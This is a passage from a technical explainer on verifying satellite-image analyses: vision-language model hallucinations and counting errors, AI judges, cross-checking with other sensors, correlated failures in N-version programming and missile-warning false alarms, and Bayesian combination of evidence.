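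Calibrating each region or land-cover type separately has a similar drawback, because every group needs its own reference data. Localized conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the place in question. Sialelli and colleagues consider it promising, but say that adapting it to the size and variety of global maps is an open problem. The adjustable limits in the tree-height study can be used now and widen the ranges in difficult places, but they still guarantee coverage only on average.

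The most direct way to test whether predicted uncertainty reflects model ignorance is to leave a whole region out of training and see whether the uncertainty rises there and matches the actual errors. A test that leaves out only scattered pixels is much easier to pass, because the training data still includes their neighbours. A simpler check measures how far the new images are from the training images in brightness, texture or other inputs. It needs no ground truth and can run before the model does, but it shows only that a place is unfamiliar and can't predict how wrong the output will be.

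Sialelli and colleagues suggest that producers describe the uncertainty layer as unverified where there are no reference data and no comparable region to test on. An analyst should give very little weight to low uncertainty for a building in such an area.

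## Checking what a language model says about an image

A description of an image can be wrong even when every pixel is real. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. An encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A language model takes these numbers and the question and writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything before it. Which words are likely depends partly on the image and partly on patterns in the training data, such as aircraft appearing at airports. This process does not require the model to locate an object before mentioning it.

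*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces one error through a model's layers. The correct answer, "No", had a high probability in several middle layers, but "Yes" overtook it in the last one. In another example, a model wrongly began its answer about a bridge with "Yes", which led it to describe how many bridges there were and where.

### Small objects in huge scenes

Most models accept only a few million pixels, so software shrinks a scene of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels at least fivefold in each direction. In an example from *GeoScope* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a car 15 pixels long shrinks to two or three. Objects are also harder to recognize from overhead, because they can point in any direction and show only their tops. According to *GeoSolver* (2026), when commercial models draw a box around a named object in a satellite image, the overlap with the correct box is typically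 below 15%.

Counting fails in a regular way. Deng and colleagues tested eight open models on crops of aerial images with known numbers of vehicles, ships or storage tanks. Most models undercounted once a crop held more than about five objects. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 10 for a crop with 33 vehicles, and above 160 objects its answers averaged 57% too low. Beyond five objects, the average answer roughly follows

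c(n) = a·n^γ

where n is the true number. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a is 1.36 and γ is 0.76, so 40 objects produce an answer of about 22. Cutting the image into four parts with ten objects each gives about 8 per part, or 31 in total, which is closer.

Cutting also causes errors, because the models tend to report objects in empty parts. They reported an average of 0.8 to 2.4 objects per empty part, depending on the model, and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 1.56. If an image is cut into quarters and its three objects all lie in one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B would be expected to report about 3 + 3 × 1.56, or 7.7, objects. To limit these errors, Deng and colleagues cut a view only if the model counts more than five objects in it, or counts none in a view that software has shrunk.

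What a language model says about relative positions is also unreliable. When two objects were already marked with coloured rectangles, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the correct direction from one to the other only about two thirds of the time. A short program that computed the direction from the rectangles was right every time.

### Measuring the errors

Zhou and colleagues built a test of 2,023 questions about black-and-white and colour images, each with a reference answer. They define five types of error. Two concern the whole image, covering its attributes, such as the kind of sensor or the resolution, and the scene it shows. The other three concern an object's existence, its appearance and its relation to other objects. Three experts wrote 1,080 of the questions, including misleading ones that ask, for example, where a ship is when the image doesn't contain one.

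Experts then scored 300 answers from each of seven models. Specialised training did not guarantee reliability, as the share of answers free of hallucination ranged from 36% for LHRS-Bot, a model specialised in satellite images, to 69% for mPLUG-Owl3, a general model.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, also examined the reasoning behind each answer. Their test, RSHBench, has 371 questions and sorts errors into seven types. Three are factual (a wrong object, attribute or position) and four are logical (invalid reasoning, an unjustified cause, a contradiction, and a function or meaning that the image doesn't show). The instructions told every model not to guess and to admit when the image couldn't settle the question. Three AI judges then labelled each response by majority vote. The eight models tested without a corrective method each hallucinated in 47%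 to 61% of their responses, with GPT-4o at 47% and Claude 3.7 at 56%. Wrong objects were usually the most common error.

They trace many of these errors to the model either not finding the relevant part of the scene or finding it but not making out the detail. Their remedy, RADAR, compares where the model attends when given the question with where it attends when asked about the scene in general. If the difference points to one area, RADAR crops the image there, repeats the process inside the crop, and gives the model both the crop and the marked full image.

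FaithRS, an October 2026 system from the same group, uses hallucination labels in training. Liu and colleagues collected about 43,000 model responses to 5,000 image questions, labelled them by majority vote of three AI judges, and trained a small detector on them. During training, a model answers a question, the detector lists the unsupported claims, and the model revises its response. If the answer was right but the reasoning wasn't, the model is instructed to keep the answer.

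The table shows what the remedies gained.

| Remedy | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the question may contain false information | Qwen2-VL | Answers free of hallucination | 70.4% | 74.6% |
| The same warning, plus a description of the scene | LLaVA-1.5 | Answers free of hallucination | 50.1% | 60.9% |
| Further training on 30,000 questions and answers | Qwen2-VL | Answers free of hallucination | 70.4% | 77.3% |
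| RADAR | GeoZero | Responses with hallucination | 49.9% | 38.8% |
| FaithRS | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Average accuracy on four tests | 47.3% | 58.9% |
| FaithRS | Qwen3.5-9B | Average accuracy on four tests | 68.9% | 72.2% |

The abstract of *RSHallu* reports its largest gain as 21.63 percentage points, but the increase from 50.1% to 60.9% is 10.8 points, and the larger figure is the relative increase. The FaithRS figures measure correct answers rather than hallucinations, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.5% on one of the four tests. Liu and colleagues also report that hallucinations in the smallest model's final responses fell from over 85% to below 10% during training. However, the detector that measured this fall also supplied the corrections and part of the reward. It was also given the correct answer, which an analyst doesn't have, so the fall is weak evidence of how well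 the model would perform in use.

### Results for newer models

Many of the models in these tests are now old, but newer ones still make counting errors. Deng and colleagues list scores on UHR-Micro, a test with very small objects, where a perfect count earns 100 and a count that is off by half earns 50. For counts over a whole image, GPT-5.5 scored 37, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37 and Claude Sonnet 5 14. The models were much better at judging the direction between two marked objects, scoring 82%, 96% and 85% respectively.

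The most recent results come from Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*), who asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count damaged buildings and blocked roads in images taken before and after disasters. The table shows the average error per pair of images, next to the error from always answering zero.

| Count | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Always zero |
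|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 4.74 | 5.97 | 9.31 |
| Blocked road segments | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Destroyed homes | 0.49 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| Destroyed buildings surrounded by vegetation | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.28 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than always answering zero on four of the eight questions in the study, and Claude did on one. Because an undercount is never further from the truth than zero, a model that does worse than zero on average must report more than twice the true number in at least some images. Some of the extra "destroyed homes" may be real buildings that the model mislabeled, but the error would misdirect a relief team either way.

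Gupta and colleagues' own system had the lowest error on all eight questions. It locates each building, classifies it and then counts with ordinary code, so a user can look up every building included in a total.

### Checking one claim

An analyst can apply the same principle to a finished description:

1. Split the description into single claims.
2. Require a location for every object.
3. Crop the image at each location and ask again.
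4. Run a separate object detector there.
5. Ask about objects known to be absent.
6. Accept "cannot tell" as an answer.

None of the studies cited here tested the six steps together. Suppose a model describes a 0.5 m satellite image of an airport, 10,000 pixels wide, as showing "three aircraft on the apron", the paved area where aircraft park. This description is correct only if all three objects are aircraft, all three are on the apron, and no other aircraft are there.

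The analyst asks the model for a box around each aircraft and gets boxes A, B and C. If the model draws boxes badly, the analyst can use another model trained for the task. On one satellite test, GeoSolver's boxes overlapped the correct ones by at least 75% in 68% of cases. If a box lands on bare concrete, the aircraft may still exist, because the model may have drawn the box badly, but the claim has no support.

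The crops should come from the full-resolution original, because a sharpened copy may contain fabricated pixels. An 8 m light aircraft is 16 pixels long in the original and about three in the shrunken scene. The analyst leaves a margin around each object and starts a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second. "What is in the centre of this image?" is a better question than "Is this aircraft parked?", which assumes the object is an aircraft. Cropping can also remove useful context. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an older cropping method lowered one model's accuracy on a general satellite test from 65.4% to 63.5%, while RADAR, which keeps the full image alongside the crop, raised it to 67.7%.

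Suppose the model describes wings and a tail in crops A and B but answers "cannot tell" for C, which could be a light aircraft or a fuel truck. A detector trained on aircraft seen from above then finds A and B but not C. It also finds a fourth object, D, that the description left out. A crop of D also shows an aircraft.

The detector also needs testing. Deng and colleagues tried three detectors that search for any object named in words. In image crops with one to five objects, the detectors reported roughly four to ten times the true number. *GroundCount* (2026) found that giving a detector's output to a language model raised the model's counting accuracy by 6.6 percentage points in the best case, to 81.3%. This may improve the answer, but a model that has seen the detector's boxes can't check them independently.

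For the control questions, the analyst picks clearly empty stretches of apron and asks the model how many aircraft each contains. Even after ten correct answers out of ten, the model could still report aircraft in up to 26% of such crops, at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Thirty correct answers out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%. If the model reports aircraft in several empty crops, its answers for A, B and D deserve little weight.

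The option to answer "cannot tell" also needs controls. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked four models about everyday scenes without showing them any image. Three never refused to answer, and the fourth refused 21 of 700 counting questions. Models also say that an image lacks information it does contain. In a satellite counting test that Deng and colleagues used, "the image does not show the number" was correct for 5 of 1,226 questions, but four models chose it for 18% to 57% of those they were asked. The wording should therefore separate "I see no aircraft here" from "I can't tell whether there is one". *VB* (2026), a test using ordinary photographs, does this with three possible answers: visibly true, visibly false and abstain.

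Finally, the analyst compares the boxes with a map of the airport to see which ones lie on the apron. This is more reliable than asking the model.

| Part of the claim | Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are aircraft on the apron | Crops, detector and map agree | Accept |
| C is an aircraft on the apron | "Cannot tell", and no detection | Leave open |
| There are no others | D is also an aircraft on the apron | Reject |

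The analyst can report at least three aircraft on the apron and one unidentified object. If C is a truck, the model's total of three was correct only because it invented one aircraft and missed another, so checking the total alone would have missed both errors. Naming the aircraft type would need separate evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 3 out of 100 on UHR-Micro questions that mostly ask for a specific type, such as an Airbus A220.

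### A second language model as judge

A second model is most useful when it has something to compare the claim with. *GeoArbiter* (2026) describes a judge model that splits a description into claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unverifiable against a list of reference facts. This catches contradictions well, for example with an airport's records. But the judge never sees the image, so it can't determine whether an aircraft was at the airport that morning.

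Judges that do see the image vary widely in quality. Liu and colleagues compared their three RSHBench judges with human labels on 100 responses. GPT-5.2 agreed with people 95% of the time, Qwen3-max 75% and Gemini 3 Pro 67%. The choice of judge can affect whether a remedy appears to work. RADAR reduced the hallucination rate by about 12 points according to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max, but the rate stayed at about 64% according to Gemini. The reduction is probably real, since Gemini agreed least with people.

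Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for comparing them with people. Qwen3-max matched the majority of the three judges 93% of the time, far more often than it matched human labels. All three judges also had the reference answer, so even the 95% figure may not hold for an analyst's work, where no reference exists.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small judge model, based on Qwen2-VL, that works without reference answers. It gave all seven models higher reliability ratings than the experts did. It passed 69% of GeoChat's answers, while the experts passed 44%. It ranked Qwen2-VL first with 87%, while the experts ranked it third with 68%. The experts' top three were almost level, so the ranking alone doesn't prove that the judge favours its base model, but the 19-point gap is a good reason not to use a model to judge closely related ones.

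Models of different sizes can also make the same error. All three sizes of FaithRS described a sports field as blue and white when the reference answer was blue, red and yellow, so checking one model's answer against the other two would have made the wrong answer seem correct.

A misleading question can also fool a judge model. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model claimed that a ship was moving fast, citing its wake. The small judge accepted the claim although it did not match the image, and the researchers suggest that the question may have misled the judge about whether a ship was there. To reduce that risk, the analyst should give a judge from a different model family the full-resolution crop and an open question, without the first model's answer, and then compare the two answers.

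## Looking again with a different sensor

Running a second model on the same image can only produce another scene that fits that image. A new measurement rules out some of these scenes, because a scene now has to fit both measurements.

In the earlier examples, the shed's pixel reads 0.19 and the pixels around it read 0.16. If the satellite takes a second image with its pixel grid shifted 5 m east, one new pixel will cover the eastern half of the old one and another will cover the western half. If the shed lies wholly in the eastern half, the eastern pixel will read 0.19 and the western one 0.16, whereas uniform soil at 0.19 would give 0.175 in both. Each reading differs by 0.015, three times the noise of 0.005, so the analyst can probably rule out uniform soil. Only ten of the shed's 24 possible positions lie wholly in the eastern half, and a third image, shifted 5 m north, could reduce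 these to four.

A patch of dry, pale earth filling the same 5 m square would fit all three images just as well. To tell a shed from dry earth, the analyst needs finer pixels or a sensor that responds to something other than reflected sunlight.

### What each kind of second look adds

The table lists the options roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Second look | What it adds | What can still mislead the analyst |
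|---|---|---|
| More frames from the same sensor | New pixel positions and fresh noise | Calibration errors, and anything with the same colour as the feature |
| Another satellite of the same kind | A different instrument, viewing angle and time | Anything with the same colour as the feature |
| A different physical signal, such as heat or radar echoes | A response to another property of the object | Poor alignment, or change between the two dates |
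| Observation from an aircraft or on the ground | Detail much finer than the feature | Arriving too late, or at the wrong place |

Extra frames are easy to get from Sentinel-2, whose satellites return about every five days. In *Beyond Pretty Pictures*, Retnanto, Le and colleagues (2025) explain that networks that combine several frames stay closer to the physical signal, while networks that sharpen a single frame are prone to inventing structures. Their network, SEN4x, does both. It merges eight Sentinel-2 images, using the small position errors between them as extra samples, and adds detail learned from 1.2 m images. In Hanoi, land-cover maps made from its output scored 2.7 points higher than maps from single-frame sharpening alone and 12.9 points higher than maps from multi-frame merging alone, so the learned detail helped much more than the extra frames did.

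That makes SEN4x a good mapping tool, but the eight original frames are more useful than the merged image for checking a doubtful building. The frames can be up to two years older or newer than the sharp image used for comparison, and the software fills masked pixels with an average from the other dates. The merged image could therefore mix an empty field with a house built on it later.

### How to make the comparison

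1. Work out how the feature would look to the second sensor if it were real, and how likely the sensor would be to detect it.
2. Align the two images on fixed landmarks nearby, such as road junctions, and not on the doubtful feature.
3. Compare the dates and list what could have changed between them.
4. Compare the original measurements, not products that a network has already processed.
5. Record a failure to see the feature together with the chance of detection from step 1.

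Step 1 should come before anyone opens the second image, because it is easy to explain away a blank result afterwards.

Misalignment and changes on the ground can complicate comparisons between sensors. For *MuS2*, a test set for multi-frame sharpening, Kowaleczko, Tarasiewicz and colleagues (2022) paired each of 91 sharp WorldView-2 scenes with 14 or 15 Sentinel-2 images. They aligned the images only to the nearest whole pixel, so a threefold enlargement could be up to three of its own pixels out of place. To correct for this, they searched for the shift that gave the best agreement across the whole scene. Even so, in some areas a blurry enlargement matched the sharp image better than the output of any of four sharpening networks. Most of these areas were farmland, and they suggest that the ground may have changed between the dates.

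They also found that pixel-by-pixel scores depended more on differences between the sensors and dates than on the accuracy of the reconstructed detail. An analyst who subtracts one satellite's image from another's will mostly see differences in season and light. Looking for the particular feature in bands that both sensors record is better. Sentinel-2 and WorldView-2 had only four pairs of bands similar enough to compare.

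Step 4 prevents false agreement. If the analyst sharpens the second satellite's image with the same network, the network may add the same shed. For the same reason, the analyst should use the original radar image rather than one that a model has translated into colour.

### A small fire in large pixels

Suppose a thermal sensor with 200 m pixels detects a fire at night, and the analyst looks for it in images from a weather satellite with 2 km pixels. The fire covers 400 m² and burns at 800 kelvin (about 530 °C), while the ground is at 300 kelvin (27 °C). At a wavelength of 3.9 µm, each square metre of the fire gives off about 2,200 times as much radiation as a square metre of ground. If the fire fills a fraction p of a pixel, the pixel's radiation relative to plain ground is

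(1 − p) + 2,200p

The fire fills 1% of the 200 m pixel, so that pixel receives 23 times the normal radiation and appears about 100 kelvin too warm. The fire fills only 0.01% of the 2 km pixel, which receives 1.22 times the normal radiation and appears 5 kelvin too warm.

Ground temperature also varies from pixel to pixel. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 kelvin, and the detection software flags any pixel at least 8 kelvin warmer than its surroundings.

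| Fire | Apparent warming of the 2 km pixel | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 K | 0.4% |
| 400 m² | 5 K | 15% |
| 1,000 m² | 11 K | 85% |
| 4,000 m² | 31 K | over 99% |

The weather satellite has an 85% chance of showing nothing if the 400 m² fire is there and a 99.6% chance if it isn't. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing from a blank result and should record it as weak evidence. For a 4,000 m² fire, a blank result in a clear sky would be strong evidence that the fire had gone out or had never existed. Thin cloud or smoke would weaken that evidence by lowering the chance of detection.

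A flag would be useful for any of these fires, since only 0.4% of pixels without a fire are flagged. But a 2 km pixel covers as much ground as a hundred 200 m pixels, so the heat could come from a different fire a kilometre away.

### A building in radar images

Suppose a sharpened image shows a barn in a field, and the analyst looks for the barn in radar images. If the barn's long wall faces the radar, the pulse bounces off the ground and the wall and returns to the sensor. If the wall stands at an angle, most of the pulse bounces away. Assume the barn's pixel is on average eight times as bright as the field when the wall faces the radar and 1.5 times as bright when it doesn't.

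Speckle makes any single radar image unreliable. In an image with no averaging, a pixel with average brightness m exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/m). To keep false alarms to about one pixel in a thousand, the analyst must set the threshold at seven times the brightness of the field. Averaging ten passes smooths out much of the speckle, so the threshold can drop to twice that brightness.

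| What is there | Flagged in one pass | Flagged in the average of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Barn with its wall facing the radar | 42% | over 99% |
| Barn at an angle | 1% | 14% |
| Empty field | 0.1% | 0.5% |

How strongly the barn's absence from the radar image counts against its existence depends mostly on which way its wall faces. If the wall faces the radar, a blank after ten passes nearly rules the barn out. If the wall stands at an angle, a real barn still has an 86% chance of leaving a blank. The sharpened image shows which way the supposed wall faces, so the analyst can tell which row of the table applies. The Sentinel-1 radar satellites also view the ground from one side on northbound passes and the other on southbound passes, and one side may face the wall more directly.

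The table assumes that speckle is independent from one date to the next. That is roughly true of crops, but a building's echo changes little between passes from the same side, so ten passes help less than the table indicates. An object's height also shifts the position of its echo. With the radar 40° from vertical, the echo from a roof 6 m high appears about 7 m too close to the sensor. Even a bright echo in the right place confirms only that something hard and upright stands there, which could be a metal fence or parked machinery.

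### When separate checks fail together

Suppose two building detectors each raise a false alarm on 1% of empty fields. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one empty field in 10,000, but if a fifth of each detector's false alarms came from the same outdated map, that number would rise to about 21. An analyst who sees only that the detectors agree can't tell whether they share a source of error.

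The classic test of assumed independence comes from software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Interest has revived now that language models make code cheap to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

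Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California write a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked from the same specification but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same test about 126 times. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

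Programs from both universities contained the same faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie in a line. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Similarly, a faint 3 m track in a satellite image is probably hard for any network.

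The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say they don't know whether the result extends to others. They conclude that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that separate versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

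Testing for independence also takes many trials. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Even the two building detectors would have to run on about three million empty fields without a joint error to show, with 95% confidence, that both are wrong on fewer than one in a million. Looking directly for shared causes of error is usually easier.

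| Shared cause | Example | A more separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two networks learned from the same images to draw a track along every pale line | The original pixels |
| Base map | A detector and an analyst both rely on an old map of buildings | A recent image of the site |
| Alignment | Two products use the same faulty elevation model | Distance from a visible landmark |
| Weather | One cloud blocks both the optical and the thermal sensor | Radar |
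| Data link | Two screens show the same corrupted message | Data taken directly from each sensor |

### Confirmation in missile warning

US missile warning relies on two physically different kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this "dual phenomenology" and describe it as an important cross-check when the data are ambiguous.

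The system also tracks which areas the second sensor can cover. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction released under freedom of information law. The instruction rates each kind of sensor green if it covers at least 75% of the area a threat could come from, and red if it covers less than 25%. Officers can therefore know in advance where a lack of radar detections would be evidence that there is no threat.

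Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and 147 about detections that might threaten North America. They called only four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior officers, and none involved an attack. Nobody had ever called the final kind, which includes the president. Most alarms clearly ended early, but the figures don't show how many ended because of a second sensor. They also can't provide a miss rate, because no attack occurred.

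A faulty computer chip, not a neural network, caused some of the best-known false alarms of a missile attack. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and bomber crews soon started their engines. The Pentagon's command post later received missile warnings too. Both posts got their data from NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, which had no sign of an attack. NORAD constantly sent the other posts test messages that gave the number of missiles as zero, and the chip, which the congressional auditor GAO priced at 46 cents in 1985 testimony, was changing some of the zeros to 2s. The false warnings returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault.

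Both command posts showed missiles, but their agreement didn't confirm an attack, because the same circuit had corrupted both messages. The posts also received some data directly from the satellites and radars, and those data showed no missiles. Before the incident, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data. This is a good argument for keeping each sensor's original data available to the person comparing satellite images.

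Test data had caused an earlier alarm, on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's computers showed a mass attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, traces the alarm to software that simulated a Soviet attack, though news reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

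Soviet forces made the same kind of mistake. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a radar unit that ran training data during an official's visit in January 1978. The data showed an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, another Soviet system mistook a missile path used for calibration for a real one. The two countries ran separate warning systems but made similar errors, as the programmers in Virginia and California did.

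The false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the processing of a real signal. Software at a Soviet command centre reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later it reported several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it didn't show a launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alerts as a false alarm. A commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

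The picture and the alarm came from the same satellites, so Petrov's check was closer to comparing an output with its original measurement than to using a second sensor. The second sensor was ground radar. It would have detected the missiles minutes later but showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. A radar built to track missiles is very likely to detect a real attack, so a blank screen at that point was strong evidence against one, unlike a blank 2 km pixel in the small-fire case. Petrov also doubted that the United States would attack with so few missiles. Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated, because others would probably have recognised the alarm as false. But records of Soviet incidents are incomplete, and most accounts rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

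There is not always time to wait for a second sensor. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but shorter-range missiles take much less. Hayes explains that for those, the 2011 instruction gives priority to the fastest possible report and accepts more false ones. The instruction rates satellite coverage of an area as fully adequate only if two infrared satellites can view all of it from different angles. The second satellite helps to locate the missile, but since both respond to heat, another hot source could cause a false detection in both.

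## Combining the evidence into one decision

An analyst who has worked through the checks may hold several partial answers, such as a detector's flag, a small residual and a blank radar image. Bayes' rule combines them. For each result, the analyst works out how much more often it occurs when the feature is real than when it isn't. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

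where the odds are the probability that the feature is real divided by the probability that it isn't. A ratio above 1 supports the feature and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of 1 means the analyst has learned nothing.

### Getting a ratio from labelled cases

Suppose a fire detector has flagged 2,000 pixels, and ground crews later find that 1,000 were fires and 1,000 were false alarms. A second sensor confirmed 800 of the fires and 10 of the false alarms. A confirmation has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.01 = 80, and a failure to confirm has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2.

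The ratio is unreliable when there are few false alarms to count. If crews had visited only 100 false alarms and the sensor had wrongly confirmed one of them, the true rate of wrong confirmations could be as high as 4.7% (at 95% confidence) and the ratio as low as 17. If the sensor had confirmed none, the calculated ratio would be infinite, but a true rate of 3% would still be possible, which gives a ratio of about 27.

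Several examples from earlier sections can be converted in the same way.

| Result | Chance if the feature is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather satellite flags a supposed 1,000 m² fire | 85% | 0.4% | 210 |
| Weather satellite shows nothing at a supposed 400 m² fire | 85% | 99.6% | 0.85 |
| Ten radar passes show nothing where a barn would stand at an angle | 86% | 99.5% | 0.86 |
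| Output passes a residual test that the software forces it to pass | about 100% | about 100% | 1 |

### A worked example with wildfires

Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues (2026), in *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints*, report that fires made up 0.0112% of the valid pixels in their test set of thermal satellite images, which is odds of about 1 to 8,900. A hypothetical detector that flags 90% of fire pixels and 0.1% of the others has a likelihood ratio of 900, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 10. Confirmation from the second sensor, which has a ratio of 80, raises them to about 8 to 1.

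Suppose the two sensors share a cause of error, so the second confirms 20% of the detector's false alarms instead of 1%. The ratio drops from 80 to 4. The table shows the counts for 10 million pixels.

| Pixels | Fires | Not fires | Share that are fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,120 | 9,998,880 | 0.0112% |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,008 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Flagged, then confirmed by a separate sensor | 806 | 100 | 89% |
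| Flagged, then confirmed despite a shared failure | 806 | 2,000 | 29% |

Sunglint could cause such a failure. Rötzer and colleagues report that it persistently causes false alarms in their model, which uses a single infrared band. A second satellite that used the same band and passed minutes later at a similar angle might record the same glint.

An analyst would not discover this by testing the second sensor on randomly chosen pixels. It might confirm 1% of those and 20% of the glinting ones. The labelled cases therefore have to be pixels that the detector has already flagged, because the ratio needed is

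P(confirmed | fire and flagged) / P(confirmed | no fire and flagged)

Multiplying ratios that someone measured separately for each check is correct only if the checks fail independently.

The base rate needs the same care. Every scene in Rötzer and colleagues' dataset contains at least one confirmed fire, so fires are probably rarer in ordinary images. Even within the dataset, fire pixels made up 0.0182% of the training images but 0.0058% of the validation images. Using those base rates would change the 89% to 93% and 81%, respectively. If fires were ten times rarer than in the test set, it would be 45%.

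Agreement with another satellite can't replace labelled cases. In one scene, Rötzer and colleagues compared their model's detections with those of VIIRS, a widely used fire sensor. The two had 103 clusters of fire pixels in common, while VIIRS found another 33 and the model another 3. VIIRS matched 97% of the model's detections, but nobody checked on the ground which clusters were fires, so the comparison can't show how often VIIRS would confirm a false alarm.

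### Four ways to arrange the checks

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Tracing an error | Use on satellite data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade: a cheap check, then a costly one | Add up over the stages | Fall if the stages fail separately | Easy, because each stage leaves a result | Tested for forest loss; proposed for fires |
| Parallel checks with a vote | Fall, because one miss can be outvoted | Fall unless the voters share a cause of error | Easy if the system saves every vote | In operation for floods |
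| One fused network | Can fall for features that are faint in every sensor | Depend on the training images | Hard, because there is only one score | A statistical version exists for tree loss |
| A detection that directs another sensor | Depend on the first detection and on a satellite being free | Fall if the new image is separate evidence | Easy if the system saves both images | A design for ship tracking |

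The wildfire example is a cascade, so the second sensor examines about 11,000 pixels instead of 10 million. But a fire has to pass both stages, so the system finds only 72% of fires (0.9 × 0.8). The second sensor never examines the 112 fire pixels that the detector missed. This is a reason to set the first threshold low and let the second stage remove the extra false alarms. Rötzer and colleagues suggest fast detection on the satellite followed by heavier computation on the ground as future work.

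With three independent detectors as good as the one in the example, a two-out-of-three vote would find 97% of the fires and raise only about 30 false alarms in 10 million pixels. About 97% of its reports would be true. If a tenth of each detector's false alarms came from a cause shared by all three, the vote would raise about 1,000 false alarms and only 52% of its reports would be true.

The European Union's Global Flood Monitoring service runs three algorithms on every suitable Sentinel-1 radar image of land and marks a pixel as flooded if at least two of them do. *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service* (Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithms. One searches for dark, water-like areas in the new image alone, another compares the image with the previous one from the same orbit, and the third compares it with the brightness expected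 for that day of the year.

The different methods use the same radar image, and the results suggest that they fail together. In a global test of an older version, the flood maps had an overlap score of 43.7% with expert labels, against a target of 70%. Across all the water classes tested, scores were highest in hot, moist regions (74.2%) and lowest in hot deserts (36.2%), where dry sand can look like water in radar images.

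The service also publishes a flood likelihood for each pixel, which is the mean of the three algorithms' values. *Estimating ensemble likelihoods for the Sentinel-1 based Global Flood Monitoring product* explains that the algorithms measure uncertainty differently, so the service first converts their values to a common scale of 0 to 100. The 2023 paper uses a flood in Myanmar to show how users can see from this layer that the algorithms disagreed. Averaging is more cautious than Bayes' rule. Starting from even odds, three independent results of 90% would combine to 99.9% under Bayes' rule, but their mean is still 90%. Because the three algorithms read the same image, the mean is probably closer to the truth.

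Global Forest Watch, an online monitoring platform, combines alerts from four systems. According to *Looking for the Quickest Signal of Deforestation or Vegetation Disturbance Globally?* (Berger, Carter and colleagues, 2026), the platform issues an alert for a pixel as soon as any system reports one, and rates it "highest confidence" if several systems report it within 180 days. The first rule reduces misses and delay, and the second reduces false alarms. In the Amazon in 2021, when the platform combined three systems, users of the combined layer learned of forest loss nine days earlier on average than users of any one system.

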